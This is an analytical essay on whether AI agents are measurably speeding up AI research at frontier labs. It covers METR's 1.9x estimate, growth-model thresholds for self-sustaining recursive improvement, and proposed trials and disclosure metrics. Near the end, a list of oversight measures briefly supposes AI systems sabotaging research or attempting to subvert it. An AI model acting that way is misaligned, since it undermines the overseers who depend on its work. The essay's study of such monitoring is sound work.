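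A third explanation, from Naam, is that much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with the leading companies. If Anthropic had started a year six points behind the frontier and caught up while the frontier rose 14 points, its score would have risen 20 points. That is 1.4 times the frontier's pace, even though the frontier moved no faster than before. Catching up can also be easier than leading, because competitors have already shown what is possible.

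METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the speed-up as of October 2026, and that other factors were more important in late 2025. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the acceleration. These views are partly compatible, because ruling out training compute doesn't rule out extra spending on experiments, data and staff. Agents also cost money to run, so the same agent work could count as AI in one analysis and as spending in the other.

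If 80% of the extra pace came from AI, AI alone would have multiplied the pace by about 1.7, short of a doubling. But both numbers are uncertain enough that the true figure could easily be 2x. Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom thezvi quotes, interprets the assessment and Anthropic's policy to mean the company has already crossed the threshold. Even 1.5x is more than some well-informed people expected. Ryan Greenblatt, whose rough formula for research speed appears throughout the debate, had predicted between 1.15x and 1.3x for the year.

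METR gives other reasons for caution, according to Infobae. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate improvement in messier work. Progress may also have been unusually slow between 2023 and 2025, which would make almost any later pace look fast. On the other hand, the estimate could soon be too low if Anthropic automates more of its research. METR saw no major obstacle to continued progress in the next 12 months, but it has little confidence in that conclusion, and its view of the possible obstacles changed several times during the assessment.

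This kind of evidence is still much better than what Anthropic offered earlier in the year. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section on AI research in Anthropic's February risk report and found that it didn't adequately support its conclusion. The section relied on a staff survey that METR considered weak evidence because of its size, its wording and how hard it is for people to answer such questions accurately. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration before AI fully automates research. METR now believes such acceleration is happening.

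### From staff uplift to the pace of progress

Some of Anthropic's staff put their uplift at around 12x in October, yet the company's models were improving only about 1.9 times as fast as before. According to Infobae, METR considers the estimates very weak evidence because staff gave them with little effort in informal Slack polls. Even if the 12x figure were accurate, it would speed up progress by much less, because research needs experiments as well as labour. A large part of each new model's improvement also comes from more training compute, which agents don't directly increase.

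A rough calculation shows how much these two facts matter. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency triples every year, and cite an estimate that training compute grows four- to fivefold. If ability depends equally on both, efficiency accounts for about 42% of progress on a logarithmic scale and training compute for the other 58%. Using Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55 for labour, an uplift of U would at first change the pace of progress by a factor of

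P = 0.58 + 0.42 × U^0.55

| Researchers' uplift | Speed of research | Pace of AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2x | 1.5x | 1.2x |
| 4x | 2.1x | 1.5x |
| 8x | 3.1x | 1.9x |
| 12x | 3.9x | 2.2x |

By this formula, an uplift of 8x would explain all of METR's 1.9x, and about 6x would explain the part that METR attributes to AI. The true uplift would have to be somewhat higher, because staff already had some help from AI in the earlier period. So the measured acceleration doesn't show that staff exaggerate wildly, but it doesn't confirm their estimates either, because the exponent of 0.55 is a rough guess and a small change in it would change the answer a lot. With an exponent of 0.7, an uplift of about 5x would explain the full 1.9x.

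Kwa estimated from the growth in merged code that Anthropic's research had become 1.8 times as fast. The same distinction applies to this estimate. It is very close to METR's 1.9x, but it is an estimate of the speed of research, which by the formula above corresponds to a pace of progress of only about 1.3x.

The table suggests that uplift could have reached 2x, doubling researchers' output, without visibly bending the time-horizon trend. If the time horizon depends on efficiency and training compute in the same proportions as the ECI, a 2x uplift would shorten a doubling time of four months to about 3.3 months. A change that small is difficult to detect from a handful of models, especially now that the best ones are near the limit of what METR's tasks can measure.

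Other changes could also hide the effect. The move to reasoning models may have given the trend a one-time boost in 2024 and 2025, and as that boost faded, help from agents may have begun to replace it. The trend line would then stay straight even though its cause had changed.

Higher output may also not show up in AI progress yet because of delays. If agents double a team's output in March, the team may need until June to find and test improvements and until September to train a model that uses them. A public benchmark might not include that model until November, when the team's output may have doubled again. Comparing output and progress in the same month would make most of the extra work look useless.

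### When improvements get harder to find

Faster research may also fail to produce a lasting acceleration because each improvement makes the next one harder to find. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom et al., 2020), which Cunningham and colleagues cite, found that steady growth in industries as different as agriculture and semiconductors has required ever more research.

Economists often describe this with an equation from Charles Jones's 1995 model of growth. Applied to AI, it says that

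new improvements per year = L^λ × A^φ

Here L is the amount of research labour and A is the current level of algorithmic efficiency. The exponent λ measures how much extra labour helps when everyone works at the same time, and is below 1 if people duplicate one another's work. The exponent φ measures how past success affects the search for new improvements. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of efficiency:

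growth rate = L^λ × A^(φ−1)

Suppose efficiency has quadrupled while the number of researchers has stayed the same. If φ is 0.5, efficiency's percentage growth rate has halved, because harder problems have outweighed the help from better methods. If φ is 1, the rate is unchanged and efficiency rises exponentially. If φ is 1.5, the rate has doubled and will keep rising. According to Cunningham and colleagues, studies of past software and AI research put φ below 1, so progress would slow if the amount of research stopped growing.

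This means that a lasting rise in uplift can speed up progress only temporarily, though the models stay permanently better than they would have been. Suppose, in the simple case where λ is 1 and φ is 0, that research effort and efficiency both triple every year. If every researcher's uplift suddenly rises to 2x and stays there, efficiency grows fivefold in the first year instead of threefold, then about 3.4-fold in the second year and 3.1-fold in the third.

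Progress stays faster than before only if uplift keeps rising. If uplift doubled every six months for several years, efficiency growth would settle at about 6.4-fold a year. Including the contribution of training compute, AI progress would then hold at about 1.3 times the pace it would have without the growth in uplift. In this model, exponential growth in output per person therefore produces only a one-time increase in the pace of progress, and a forecaster who expected the ECI to curve steadily upward would miss the speedup.

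METR's figure of 1.9x is well above 1.3x. One possible reason is that uplift has recently more than doubled every six months, which gives a larger but temporary boost. Another is that the difficulty of finding improvements grows more slowly than the example assumes.

### Can progress sustain itself?

So far, uplift has been an outside cause of progress. In reality, better models raise uplift, which leads to better models. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether this loop is strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress keeps speeding up even if companies stop adding staff and chips. Their condition is that the product of three numbers must be greater than 1:

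return to research × gain in research effort per ECI point × ECI points per unit of efficiency > 1

The return to research is the growth in algorithmic efficiency that comes from a given growth in research effort. Cunningham and colleagues set it at 1 because they assume that efficiency and effort both triple each year. From Epoch AI's data on how ability rises with training compute, they estimate that each 2.7-fold gain in efficiency (one unit on a logarithmic scale) adds 6.5 points to the ECI, so a doubling adds about 4.5 points.

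The remaining number is how much one ECI point adds to research effort. It must be greater than 1/6.5, or about 15%, for the product to exceed 1. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer model raised its research productivity by more than about 15%.

To see why 15% is the threshold, suppose a company has just doubled its efficiency. Its next model is 4.5 points better. At 15% per point, that model doubles research effort, which is just enough to offset the greater difficulty of finding improvements, so the next doubling takes as long as the last. At 9% per point, effort rises by only 48%, and the next doubling takes about 1.35 times as long.

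The 9% comes from Anthropic's staff survey. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out with Claude Code in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If uplift rose from 1x to 4x over those 16 points, it grew by about 9% per point, since the sixteenth root of 4 is about 1.09.

Even this is probably too generous. Cunningham and colleagues think the 4x uplift is very likely an overestimate, and it applies only to people's work. Research effort also includes experimental compute, which doesn't quadruple when engineers work four times as fast. With Greenblatt's exponent, a 4x uplift raises total research effort only 2.1-fold, or about 5% per point. If labour's weight is one-third, roughly salaries' share of the cost of training models, the increase is 3% per point.

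A method that doesn't rely on surveys gives similar numbers. Cunningham and colleagues estimate from earlier work that a one-point improvement in a model is worth about as much as running 15% to 30% more copies of it. If running agents takes up a tenth of research spending, each point would add only about 1.5% to 3% to research effort. Agents would have to take up at least half of research spending to reach the 15% threshold. But the estimates combine two studies of older models and different tasks, and the share of spending that goes to agents is unknown.

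### How firm is the 15% threshold?

The return to research is uncertain too, mainly because estimates of algorithmic efficiency vary widely. Cunningham and colleagues list several. Training a model to predict text as well as GPT-2 takes about 700 times less compute in 2026 than it did in 2019, an improvement of about 2.5-fold a year. Gundlach and colleagues also find 2.5-fold a year for pretraining at the largest scale, but only 1.5-fold for small models. Other estimates are threefold for pretraining and either 3.5-fold or tenfold for all training stages combined. The table shows how the threshold changes if research effort triples each year and the other assumptions stay the same.

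| What the estimate covers | Yearly gain in efficiency | Return to research | Threshold per ECI point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, small models | 1.5x | 0.4 | 42% |
| Pretraining, largest models | 2.5x | 0.8 | 18% |
| Pretraining, overall | 3x | 1.0 | 15% |
| All stages | 3.5x | 1.1 | 13% |
| All stages, highest estimate | 10x | 2.1 | 7% |

If the highest estimate, a tenfold gain in efficiency a year, is right, even 9% per point is enough for self-sustaining acceleration, but that estimate is hard to reconcile with the public trend. A tenfold gain would add about 15 ECI points a year, and four- to fivefold growth in training compute would add another nine or ten. The total would be around 25 points, far more than the 14 that Epoch AI measures. A threefold gain gives a much closer total of 16 to 18. The tenfold estimate could still be right if training compute has grown more slowly since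 2024, and companies disclose too little about recent models to rule that out.

Research effort may also have grown more than threefold a year. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If total effort is now growing fivefold a year while efficiency still triples, the return to research is 0.7, and the threshold rises to 23%.

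The gain per point is probably not constant either. Cunningham and colleagues expect it to rise, and note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped research much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. An average can hide such a rise. If each of the first eight points since Claude 3.7 Sonnet had added 3% and each of the next eight had added 15%, total uplift would be almost 4x and the average gain per point would still be about 9%, but the most recent models would already be at the threshold.

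Anthropic's later polls are only weak evidence of whether this has happened. According to The Indian Express, staff reported a 12x uplift in October, double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. A doubling of research effort meets the threshold of 15% per ECI point if the internal model was at most 4.5 points better than Mythos 5. If it was nine points better, the gain would be only about 8% per point. These figures also assume that the polls are accurate and that they measure all research effort, and both assumptions are probably wrong.

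METR published its finding of a 1.9x speed-up after Cunningham and colleagues made their estimate, but the finding doesn't settle whether AI improvement amplifies itself. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, argues that fast progress is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence of a self-amplifying loop. A company can improve its models quickly by buying more chips or hiring more people, even if the loop is weak. A loop can also be strong enough to sustain itself before anyone notices, because each improvement takes time to reach the next model.

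Burtsev describes the loop with a number similar to the one epidemiologists use for infections. It measures how much an improvement in AI helps later research relative to how much harder further research becomes. Each gain leads to a larger one in the next development cycle if the number is above 1, and to a smaller one if it is below 1. Using 9% per point, the calculation by Cunningham and colleagues gives about 0.56, so an extra gain of 10 points would lead to about 5.6 extra points in the next cycle, then 3.2, then 1.8. If the number were 1.1, the gains would be 10, 11, 12.1 and 13.3, which would be hard to distinguish from steady gains for several cycles.

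Development time also limits how fast gains can grow, even in a strong loop. If each gain leads to one 1.5 times as large and a cycle takes six months, gains can grow at most 2.25-fold a year. Adding agents raises that limit only if it strengthens the loop or shortens the cycle.

### Full automation and help from outside the company

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, whose 2025 study Cunningham and colleagues cite, consider what happens once AI automates AI research. In Davidson's model, progress on a fixed supply of chips would then keep accelerating only if the return to research multiplied by labour's exponent is greater than 1. With a return of 1 and Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55, the product is 0.55, so even full automation wouldn't sustain acceleration. The highest estimate of algorithmic efficiency implies a return of 2.1, which raises the product to about 1.15, and progress would speed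 up by itself. Full automation would make the feedback loop stronger than it is today, but nobody knows the return or the exponent well enough to say whether acceleration would continue.

Loops outside a company may also strengthen a weak loop inside it. In a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper from April 2026, Davidson and colleagues study what happens when several loops reinforce one another. For AI, Cunningham and colleagues add economic loops in which better models raise revenue, which pays for more chips and data. The combined effect of all the loops must exceed 1, so if the research loop contributes 0.56, the economic ones must contribute more than 0.44. Cunningham and colleagues don't estimate the economic contribution. It depends partly on what investors expect future models to earn, because AI companies currently fund much of their spending with investors' money instead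 of revenue.

Burtsev adds that companies can strengthen one another's loops. They hire from the same pool of researchers, read the same papers and reuse the same software, so an improvement at one company may speed up research at another. The industry could then sustain acceleration even if no single company could. Companies that keep their best methods secret weaken this effect.

Even a self-sustaining acceleration might not last or be very broad. Suppose that training a model involves two steps with equal costs, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that step ten times as efficient cuts the total cost from 2 units to 1.1, a gain of 1.8x. Another tenfold improvement cuts the total only to 1.01, a further gain of 9%. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. Progress then stalls unless AI learns to improve the other step as well.

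They also think progress is more likely to accelerate first on tasks that are easy to check, such as programming and mathematics. METR's estimate for Anthropic covers tasks of this kind. Gains on these tasks may be enough to speed up AI research further, but they won't necessarily make AI much better at work where success is harder to define.

### What a weak loop means for output per researcher

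If the loop is below the threshold, output per researcher can still grow exponentially for years, but only while companies keep adding computing power and staff. The next table uses the model above, with λ = 1 and φ = 0, to show how fast algorithmic efficiency would improve if a company added no more of either, starting from threefold growth a year.

| Gain in research effort per ECI point | At the start | After one year | After two years |
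|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | 3x a year | 2.1x a year | 1.7x a year |
| 15% | 3x a year | 3x a year | 3x a year |
| 20% | 3x a year | 5.2x a year | 25x a year |

In the bottom row, growth would become infinite after about three years. In practice, the loop would first hit some limit, such as the number of experiments the company's chips can run.

A freeze would immediately remove the contribution of growing training compute, so the ECI would rise by about seven points a year instead of about 16. If each point still added 9% to a researcher's output, that output would grow 1.9-fold in a year instead of about fourfold. Efficiency would then improve more and more slowly, reducing annual growth to about 1.4-fold after two years and 1.2-fold after four. Researchers' output would still rise every year, but no longer exponentially.

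## Which measurements would tell continued growth from a slowdown?

The Decoder reports that Anthropic doubts an S-curve mainly because no flattening is visible so far. The strength of that argument depends on how soon flattening would become visible.

### Why a good fit to past data settles little

Take an exponential that starts at 1 and doubles every six months. Compare it with an S-curve that also starts at 1 and grows almost as fast at first, but has a ceiling of 20. When the exponential has reached E, the S-curve has reached

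S = 20 × E / (E + 19)

| Months | Exponential | S-curve | Exponential divided by S-curve | S-curve's growth in the last six months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | – |
| 6 | 2 | 1.9 | 1.05 | 1.9x |
| 12 | 4 | 3.5 | 1.15 | 1.8x |
| 18 | 8 | 5.9 | 1.35 | 1.7x |
| 24 | 16 | 9.1 | 1.75 | 1.5x |
| 30 | 32 | 12.5 | 2.55 | 1.4x |

The true growth rate isn't known in advance, so an analyst can also remove most of the early gap from the S-curve by choosing a slightly slower exponential. An exponential that matches the S-curve at the start and at 12 months is only 2% off at six months, but about a third too high at 24 months.

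Current surveys probably couldn't detect the gap at 12 months, when the exponential is at 4 and the S-curve is at 3.5. Suppose two-thirds of respondents give answers within a factor of two of the typical one. With 130 respondents, as in Anthropic's March poll, chance could shift the average by about 12% either way. Measuring growth requires comparing two surveys, which widens the margin of error to about 18%, more than the 15% gap. Each survey would need nearly 400 respondents to detect the gap four times out of five.

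A larger sample wouldn't remove the effect of question wording. When METR asked the same people three questions about value, the medians were more than 40% apart. By 24 months, the gap between the curves for continued growth and a slowdown is 75%, which even an imperfect survey should detect if its questions stay the same.

With a ceiling of K instead of 20, the exponential is ahead of the S-curve by a fraction (E − 1)/K. A survey that can detect only gaps of 50% or more can't detect a ceiling of 20 until output is above 7, or a ceiling of 100 until output is at 34, which is about a third of the ceiling in both cases. Seeing no flattening is therefore good evidence against a ceiling just above present output, but very weak evidence against one several times higher.

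### Success rates need a different scale

A success rate can't exceed 100%, so it has to flatten even if agents keep improving as fast as ever. Odds, the number of successes per failure, have no upper limit. When the success rate of OpenAI's agents on tasks of two to four hours doubled from 23% to 46%, the odds rose 2.85-fold, from 0.30 (23/77) to 0.85 (46/54). On tasks of four to eight hours, the odds rose 3.6-fold, although the success rate rose by about the same number of percentage points.

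The next table shows what would happen on the shorter tasks if the odds kept rising 2.85-fold every seven months.

| Date | Odds | Success rate | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 0.30 | 23% | – |
| October 2026 | 0.85 | 46% | 23 |
| May 2027 | 2.4 | 71% | 25 |
| December 2027 | 6.9 | 87% | 17 |
| July 2028 | 19.8 | 95% | 8 |

Looking only at the percentages would give the false impression that progress was running out in 2028. In a real slowdown, the odds of success would grow more slowly. If the success rate were 60% in May 2027, for example, the odds would have risen only 1.8-fold.

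Odds also flatten if some requests are impossible. If nobody could fulfil 15% of them, a perfect agent would succeed on at most 85%, or odds of 5.7, so analysts should remove such requests first. Steady growth in the odds doesn't mean steady growth in output. For an engineer who needs three hours to do a task herself and half an hour to hand it over and check it, the success rates in the table give uplifts of 1.07x, 1.4x, 2.2x, 3.4x and 4.7x. Her percentage gains grow at first and then shrink, because that half hour makes up more of the time she still spends.

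### Randomised trials of better models

The best test would compare successive models. A company would list real research tasks in advance, then choose at random whether its staff do each one with the newest model or with one from about six months earlier. Nobody would have to work without AI, so fewer people should refuse to take part or hold back tasks, as some did in METR's second trial. Cunningham and colleagues ask for a trial like this, to measure the productivity gained from extra capability. Chan and colleagues would also compare people working with AI against AI working alone. If AI alone did as well, the people directing it would add little on those tasks.

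Growth of 3.6-fold a year requires each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) to add about 9% to a researcher's output. A researcher should then produce twice as much per hour with a model that scores eight points higher. If each point added only 4.5%, the researcher would produce 1.4 times as much. METR's second trial estimated the time its 47 new developers saved to within about 12 percentage points, so a trial of similar precision could distinguish 9% per point from 4.5%. Research tasks probably vary more than the software tasks METR used, so a company might need more of them to reach that precision.

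The main drawback is lost work. If the older model makes people half as productive, and 100 researchers use it for half of their time for a month, the company loses 25 researcher-months of output. The result could also be biased in either direction. Researchers have built their habits around the newest model, which makes the older one look worse than it did when it was new. But a list of tasks written in advance leaves out work that people would attempt only with the newer model, which understates the newer model's advantage.

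A drop of half or more in the gain per ECI point from one pair of models to the next would be evidence against the forecast. A single small gain would be weaker evidence, because one model may be less suited to research than its score suggests.

### Randomised amounts of labour and computing power

A company could also give some teams extra labour, others extra compute for experiments, others both and others neither, and compare their results after three months. This would show how easily labour can replace compute, which is unclear from the historical data. Cunningham and colleagues expect such an experiment to be expensive, and suggest making it cheaper by using AI labour instead of people.

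Using AI would also let a trial increase labour by much more, because a company could give a team 16 times as many agents but could not hire 15 new people for every member. In the earlier production function with equal weights, doubling a team's labour multiplies its research by 1.33 if the elasticity of substitution is one half and by 1.46 if it is two, a difference few trials could detect. Multiplying labour by 16 multiplies research by 1.9 if the elasticity is one half and by 6.25 if it is two.

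The same people would still have to direct the extra agents, so the agents might add little even where chips were plentiful. If extra agents raised output only in teams that also received extra chips, chips would be the bottleneck. If output hardly rose even in those teams, human attention would be the more likely bottleneck. A team with a temporary surplus of chips might also run experiments it had been saving up, which would exaggerate the benefit of extra chips.

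The estimates would be rough, because the chips would have to come from other projects and a company has few teams to compare. Still, if giving a team 16 times as many agents raised its output by less than about 1.3x, better agents alone would be unlikely to keep doubling that output.

### A fixed set of research tasks

Repeating the same tasks with every new model is easier, because staff don't have to change how they work, but the tasks must stay hard enough to distinguish newer models. CORE-Bench tests whether a model can reproduce the results of published papers. According to Anthropic, AI systems went from scoring about 20% on it to saturating it in 15 months, so a test like this can't settle a two-year forecast. Anthropic also concedes that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI development.

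The tasks should therefore include projects that current models nearly always fail. In METR's pilot study with the Forecasting Research Institute, both groups of forecasters thought they would learn little from AI beating people at the day-long tasks in the RE-Bench benchmark, since many already expected it by 2027. They found success at month-long, open-ended projects more informative, and the two groups' forecasts were much closer together when they assumed it would happen.

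Month-long projects take a lot of work to set up. A human baseline from three people who each did 20 of them would take 60 researcher-months. The company would also have to keep the projects secret, because a model that had seen them in training would get an inflated score. Chan and colleagues warn that results also depend on the software around the model, so a company should run old and new models both with the same software and with the best software available for each.

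A single average across different kinds of task could be misleading. Cunningham and colleagues cite reports that models generally beat people who have 8 to 40 hours for an optimisation problem, yet solve few complex debugging problems. The average on a test made up mostly of optimisation problems would overstate how much models help researchers. Jones proposes linking AI benchmarks to the opportunities for faster progress in each field. In AI research, a company could do this by weighting each kind of task by the time it takes people.

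A halt in the rise of agents' odds of success on the hardest projects over two model generations, while scores on public benchmarks kept improving, would count against the forecast of continued growth. Rising odds would only partly support it, because agents can succeed at more tasks without making people proportionally more productive.

### Blind grading and managers' estimates

Trials measure what a model adds, but not whether a company's research has become more valuable. To measure that, a company could draw 50 finished projects at random from each half-year since 2024 and remove the dates and any mention of AI. Senior researchers from other teams would then estimate how many months of an unaided researcher's time each result was worth. Dividing each half-year's total by the hours people spent on those projects would give output per hour of human work.

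Suppose a team of constant size finished 10 projects in the first half of 2025, worth two months each on average, and 20 in the first half of 2027, worth 1.2 months each. The number of projects doubled, but the total value of the team's output rose only 20%, from 20 months to 24.

With two graders spending two hours on each project, grading the three years from 2024 to 2026 would take 1,200 hours, or seven to eight researcher-months. Grading errors would probably favour the forecast of continued growth, because old discoveries look obvious in hindsight and recent work has had less time to fail. Chan and colleagues note that defects in a scientific paper may be discovered only long after publication. If graders still found that value per person had stopped growing, that would be strong evidence against the forecast. A random sample could miss the one project that mattered most, so the company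 should grade its largest successes separately.

The easiest test that Cunningham and colleagues propose is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the computing power, and with twice as much of both. If the two separate gains multiply to less than the joint gain, each input is worth more when the other is plentiful, and the two are hard to substitute for each other. For example, a manager might expect 1.33 times as much progress from either change alone and twice as much from both. The separate gains multiply to 1.78, which is less than 2, so researchers and computing power are hard to substitute. If the product were more than 2, researchers could replace computing power fairly easily.

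Surveying managers about the value of extra researchers or chips takes an hour of each manager's time, but their answers may be unreliable. Few have ever seen their staff or chips double overnight, and a manager who wants more chips has a reason to exaggerate their value. The trend across surveys would be more useful than any single answer. If managers expected less from extra researchers in each successive survey, better AI agents would probably add less too, since they also supply labour.

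### What companies could publish

Companies already collect some of the data that would help. Chan and colleagues propose 14 measures of how far AI has automated AI research and what follows from it. Four mainly concern human control:

- tests of whether a company's oversight would catch an AI system that sabotages research
- tests for misaligned behaviour
- counts of real attempts to subvert research
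- lists of what AI may do without approval

The other ten measures bear more directly on output per person. One is performance on research tasks, and another compares people, AI and the two working together. A third is the yearly fall in the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance. Staff would report their productivity and how much AI contributed to high-stakes decisions, such as whether to launch a large training run. Companies would record how researchers spend their time, how often AI's work contains defects, how many researchers they employ and how widely those researchers' performance varies. The last two measures are how computing power is divided among uses and what share of research spending goes to computing power.

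Time records would be especially useful for testing the forecast. Chan and colleagues suggest collecting them with software that classifies what is on a researcher's screen, for example as designing an experiment, directing an agent or reviewing its output. The software would miss thinking done away from the computer, and staff might object to the surveillance. Headcount is easier to collect but harder to interpret, because AI could lead a company to employ fewer researchers by replacing them, or more by making each one more valuable.

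Cunningham and colleagues most want to know how fast algorithmic efficiency grows inside companies, how research spending divides among people, data, experiments and agents, and what share of technical advances AI produced. The table shows how much of this was public by November 2026.

| Information | Published | Still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic efficiency | Outside estimates, and OpenAI's perplexity scores and capability index | Training compute of most models since 2024 |
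| Spending by input | OpenAI's agent use at list prices and relative to labour costs | Shares of total spending, especially on running agents |
| AI's share of advances | OpenAI researchers' accounts of who had the central ideas for two models | A complete count, weighted by importance |
| Staff-reported productivity | Surveys by Anthropic and OpenAI | The same question at regular intervals |
| Researchers' time | Figures from OpenAI, including growth in safety work | A regular series of hours spent on planning and review |
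| Experiments | OpenAI's count per active experimenter | Their size and how useful the results were |

A share's growth tells us little unless we also know its level. The share of OpenAI's research compute that runs coding agents rose 100-fold, which could mean from 0.01% to 1% or from 0.5% to 50%. In the first case, the share could keep growing for some time without displacing experiments. In the second, one more doubling would take all of the company's research compute.

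The spending shares also affect how much of the growth in output is attributed to better tools. In the earlier example, output per researcher tripled while computing power per researcher doubled. With computing power at two-thirds of spending, better tools accounted for a factor of 1.9. If computing power were one-third of spending, they would account for a factor of 2.4.

Total spending can help too, but only if it is adjusted for prices. Cunningham and colleagues point out that no standard price index fits AI research, because computing power gets cheaper quickly while wages don't. If a company triples its spending, with two-thirds going to computing power that is 30% cheaper than a year ago and the rest to wages that are 10% higher, its research effort has grown about 3.7-fold.

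AI's share of advances depends heavily on how a company counts them. Suppose AI agents proposed six of a new model's ten improvements, each of which reduces the computing power needed by 1%, and people proposed the other four, each of which reduces it by 10%. AI then produced 60% of the advances by number, but only about 13% of the total saving on a logarithmic scale. Companies could publish both figures without revealing what the improvements were.

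In its September report, OpenAI said that it and other companies should have to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of its successors. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has proposed levels at which its published measures would trigger limits. Without such levels, people can interpret almost any result as support for what they already believed.

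Some of the information is too sensitive to publish in full, so Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect it confidentially and release industry totals. They also suggest that outside organisations check companies' figures, since a company might understate automation to avoid regulation. They warn that many of the measures register automation only after it has happened. If AI had automated everything except choosing research directions, automating that last task might barely change the measures while greatly speeding up progress.

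### How new observations should change the forecast

An observation is useful to the extent that it is more likely under one pattern of growth than another. Suppose someone considers continued exponential growth, slowing and saturation equally likely, then learns that the gain per ECI point shrank between two model generations. If they had put the chance of this at 20% under continued growth, 60% under slowing and 80% under saturation, their new probabilities should be 12.5%, 37.5% and 50%. Agents' total running time would probably rise in all three cases, so learning that it rose should barely change these probabilities.

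The share of time spent on planning and review can grow because AI is speeding up the rest of the work, but this growth is also an early warning of a slowdown unless AI reduces planning and review time too. For example, a project might take 100 hours without AI, including five hours of planning and review. If AI cuts the other 95 hours to 15, planning and review take up 25% of the time and output rises fivefold. If AI cuts them to five, the share is 50% and output rises tenfold. By Amdahl's law, the most that a researcher can still gain from speeding up the other work is 4x in the first case and 2x in the second.

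| Observation in the next one to two years | How belief should shift | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Graded output per researcher more than triples in a year while computing power per head stays fixed | Strongly towards continued growth | The company hired better researchers |
| Output per researcher rises only as fast as computing power per head | Towards slowing, because growth then depends on the supply of chips | Teams haven't yet adapted to better tools |
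| The gain per ECI point falls from 9% to 6% and then 4% | Towards slowing, and towards saturation if it approaches zero | Companies have tuned models to the benchmarks |
| Planning and review take a growing share of time, but fewer hours per project | Slightly towards continued growth | Researchers have switched to smaller projects |
| Planning and review take a growing share of time, and as many hours per project as before | Towards slowing now and saturation later | New safety rules require more checks |
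| ECI scores keep rising for two generations, but graded output per researcher doesn't | Strongly towards saturation | The benefits take longer than expected to appear |
| The ECI rises by seven points a year instead of 14 | Towards slowing | The index contains too few hard tasks |
| Code, tokens and agent running time keep doubling | Hardly at all | – |

Several of these observations together would be much more convincing than any one alone. For example, if capability kept rising while graded output stalled, time records could show whether researchers were held up by review. If they were, the stall might be temporary, because a better automated reviewer could restart growth.

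### A question that forecasters could answer

METR's pilot study shows how hard it is to write a question that everyone understands the same way. Its definition of a threefold acceleration even allowed about three months for adapting old methods to more computing power, but some participants still seem to have interpreted the concepts differently. The question also relied on a hypothetical expert panel to judge how much more valuable one model was than another.

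A question about output per researcher could rely on a trial instead:

> If Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI publishes a qualifying trial by 31 December 2028, will the first one find that researchers produce at least 2.5 times as much useful work per hour with a newer model as with one released 11 to 13 months earlier?

A trial would qualify if it met all of these conditions:

- The newer model came out after 1 January 2027, and each model was the company's most capable public model when it came out.
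- Staff listed at least 400 real research tasks before the company assigned a model to each one at random.
- Both groups had the same amount of computing power per task, for agents and for experiments.
- Graders who didn't know which model had helped estimated the value of every result, and counted unfinished tasks as worth nothing.
- An outside organisation had access to the full data and confirmed the result.

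The answer would depend on the trial's central estimate. If companies published two qualifying trials on the same day, the larger trial would count. If they published none, the question would have no answer. A 9% gain per ECI point implies 3.6x growth over a year, and half that gain implies 1.9x; the threshold of 2.5x lies between the two. An estimate between 1.25x and 2.5x would suggest slower growth, and one below 1.25x would suggest that better models had nearly stopped helping.

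Companies may never run such a trial, so forecasters could also use OpenAI's survey, which asked researchers how much headcount they would trade for their agents. The median answer was 40%, which implies an uplift of 1.67x. If uplift grew 3.6-fold in a year, the median should rise to about 83%, and if it grew 1.9-fold, to about 68%. Forecasters could therefore estimate the chance that OpenAI repeats the question by the end of January 2028 and reports a median of at least 75%. The result would still depend on what people imagine they would give up, but a survey would give results sooner than a trial and cost almost nothing.
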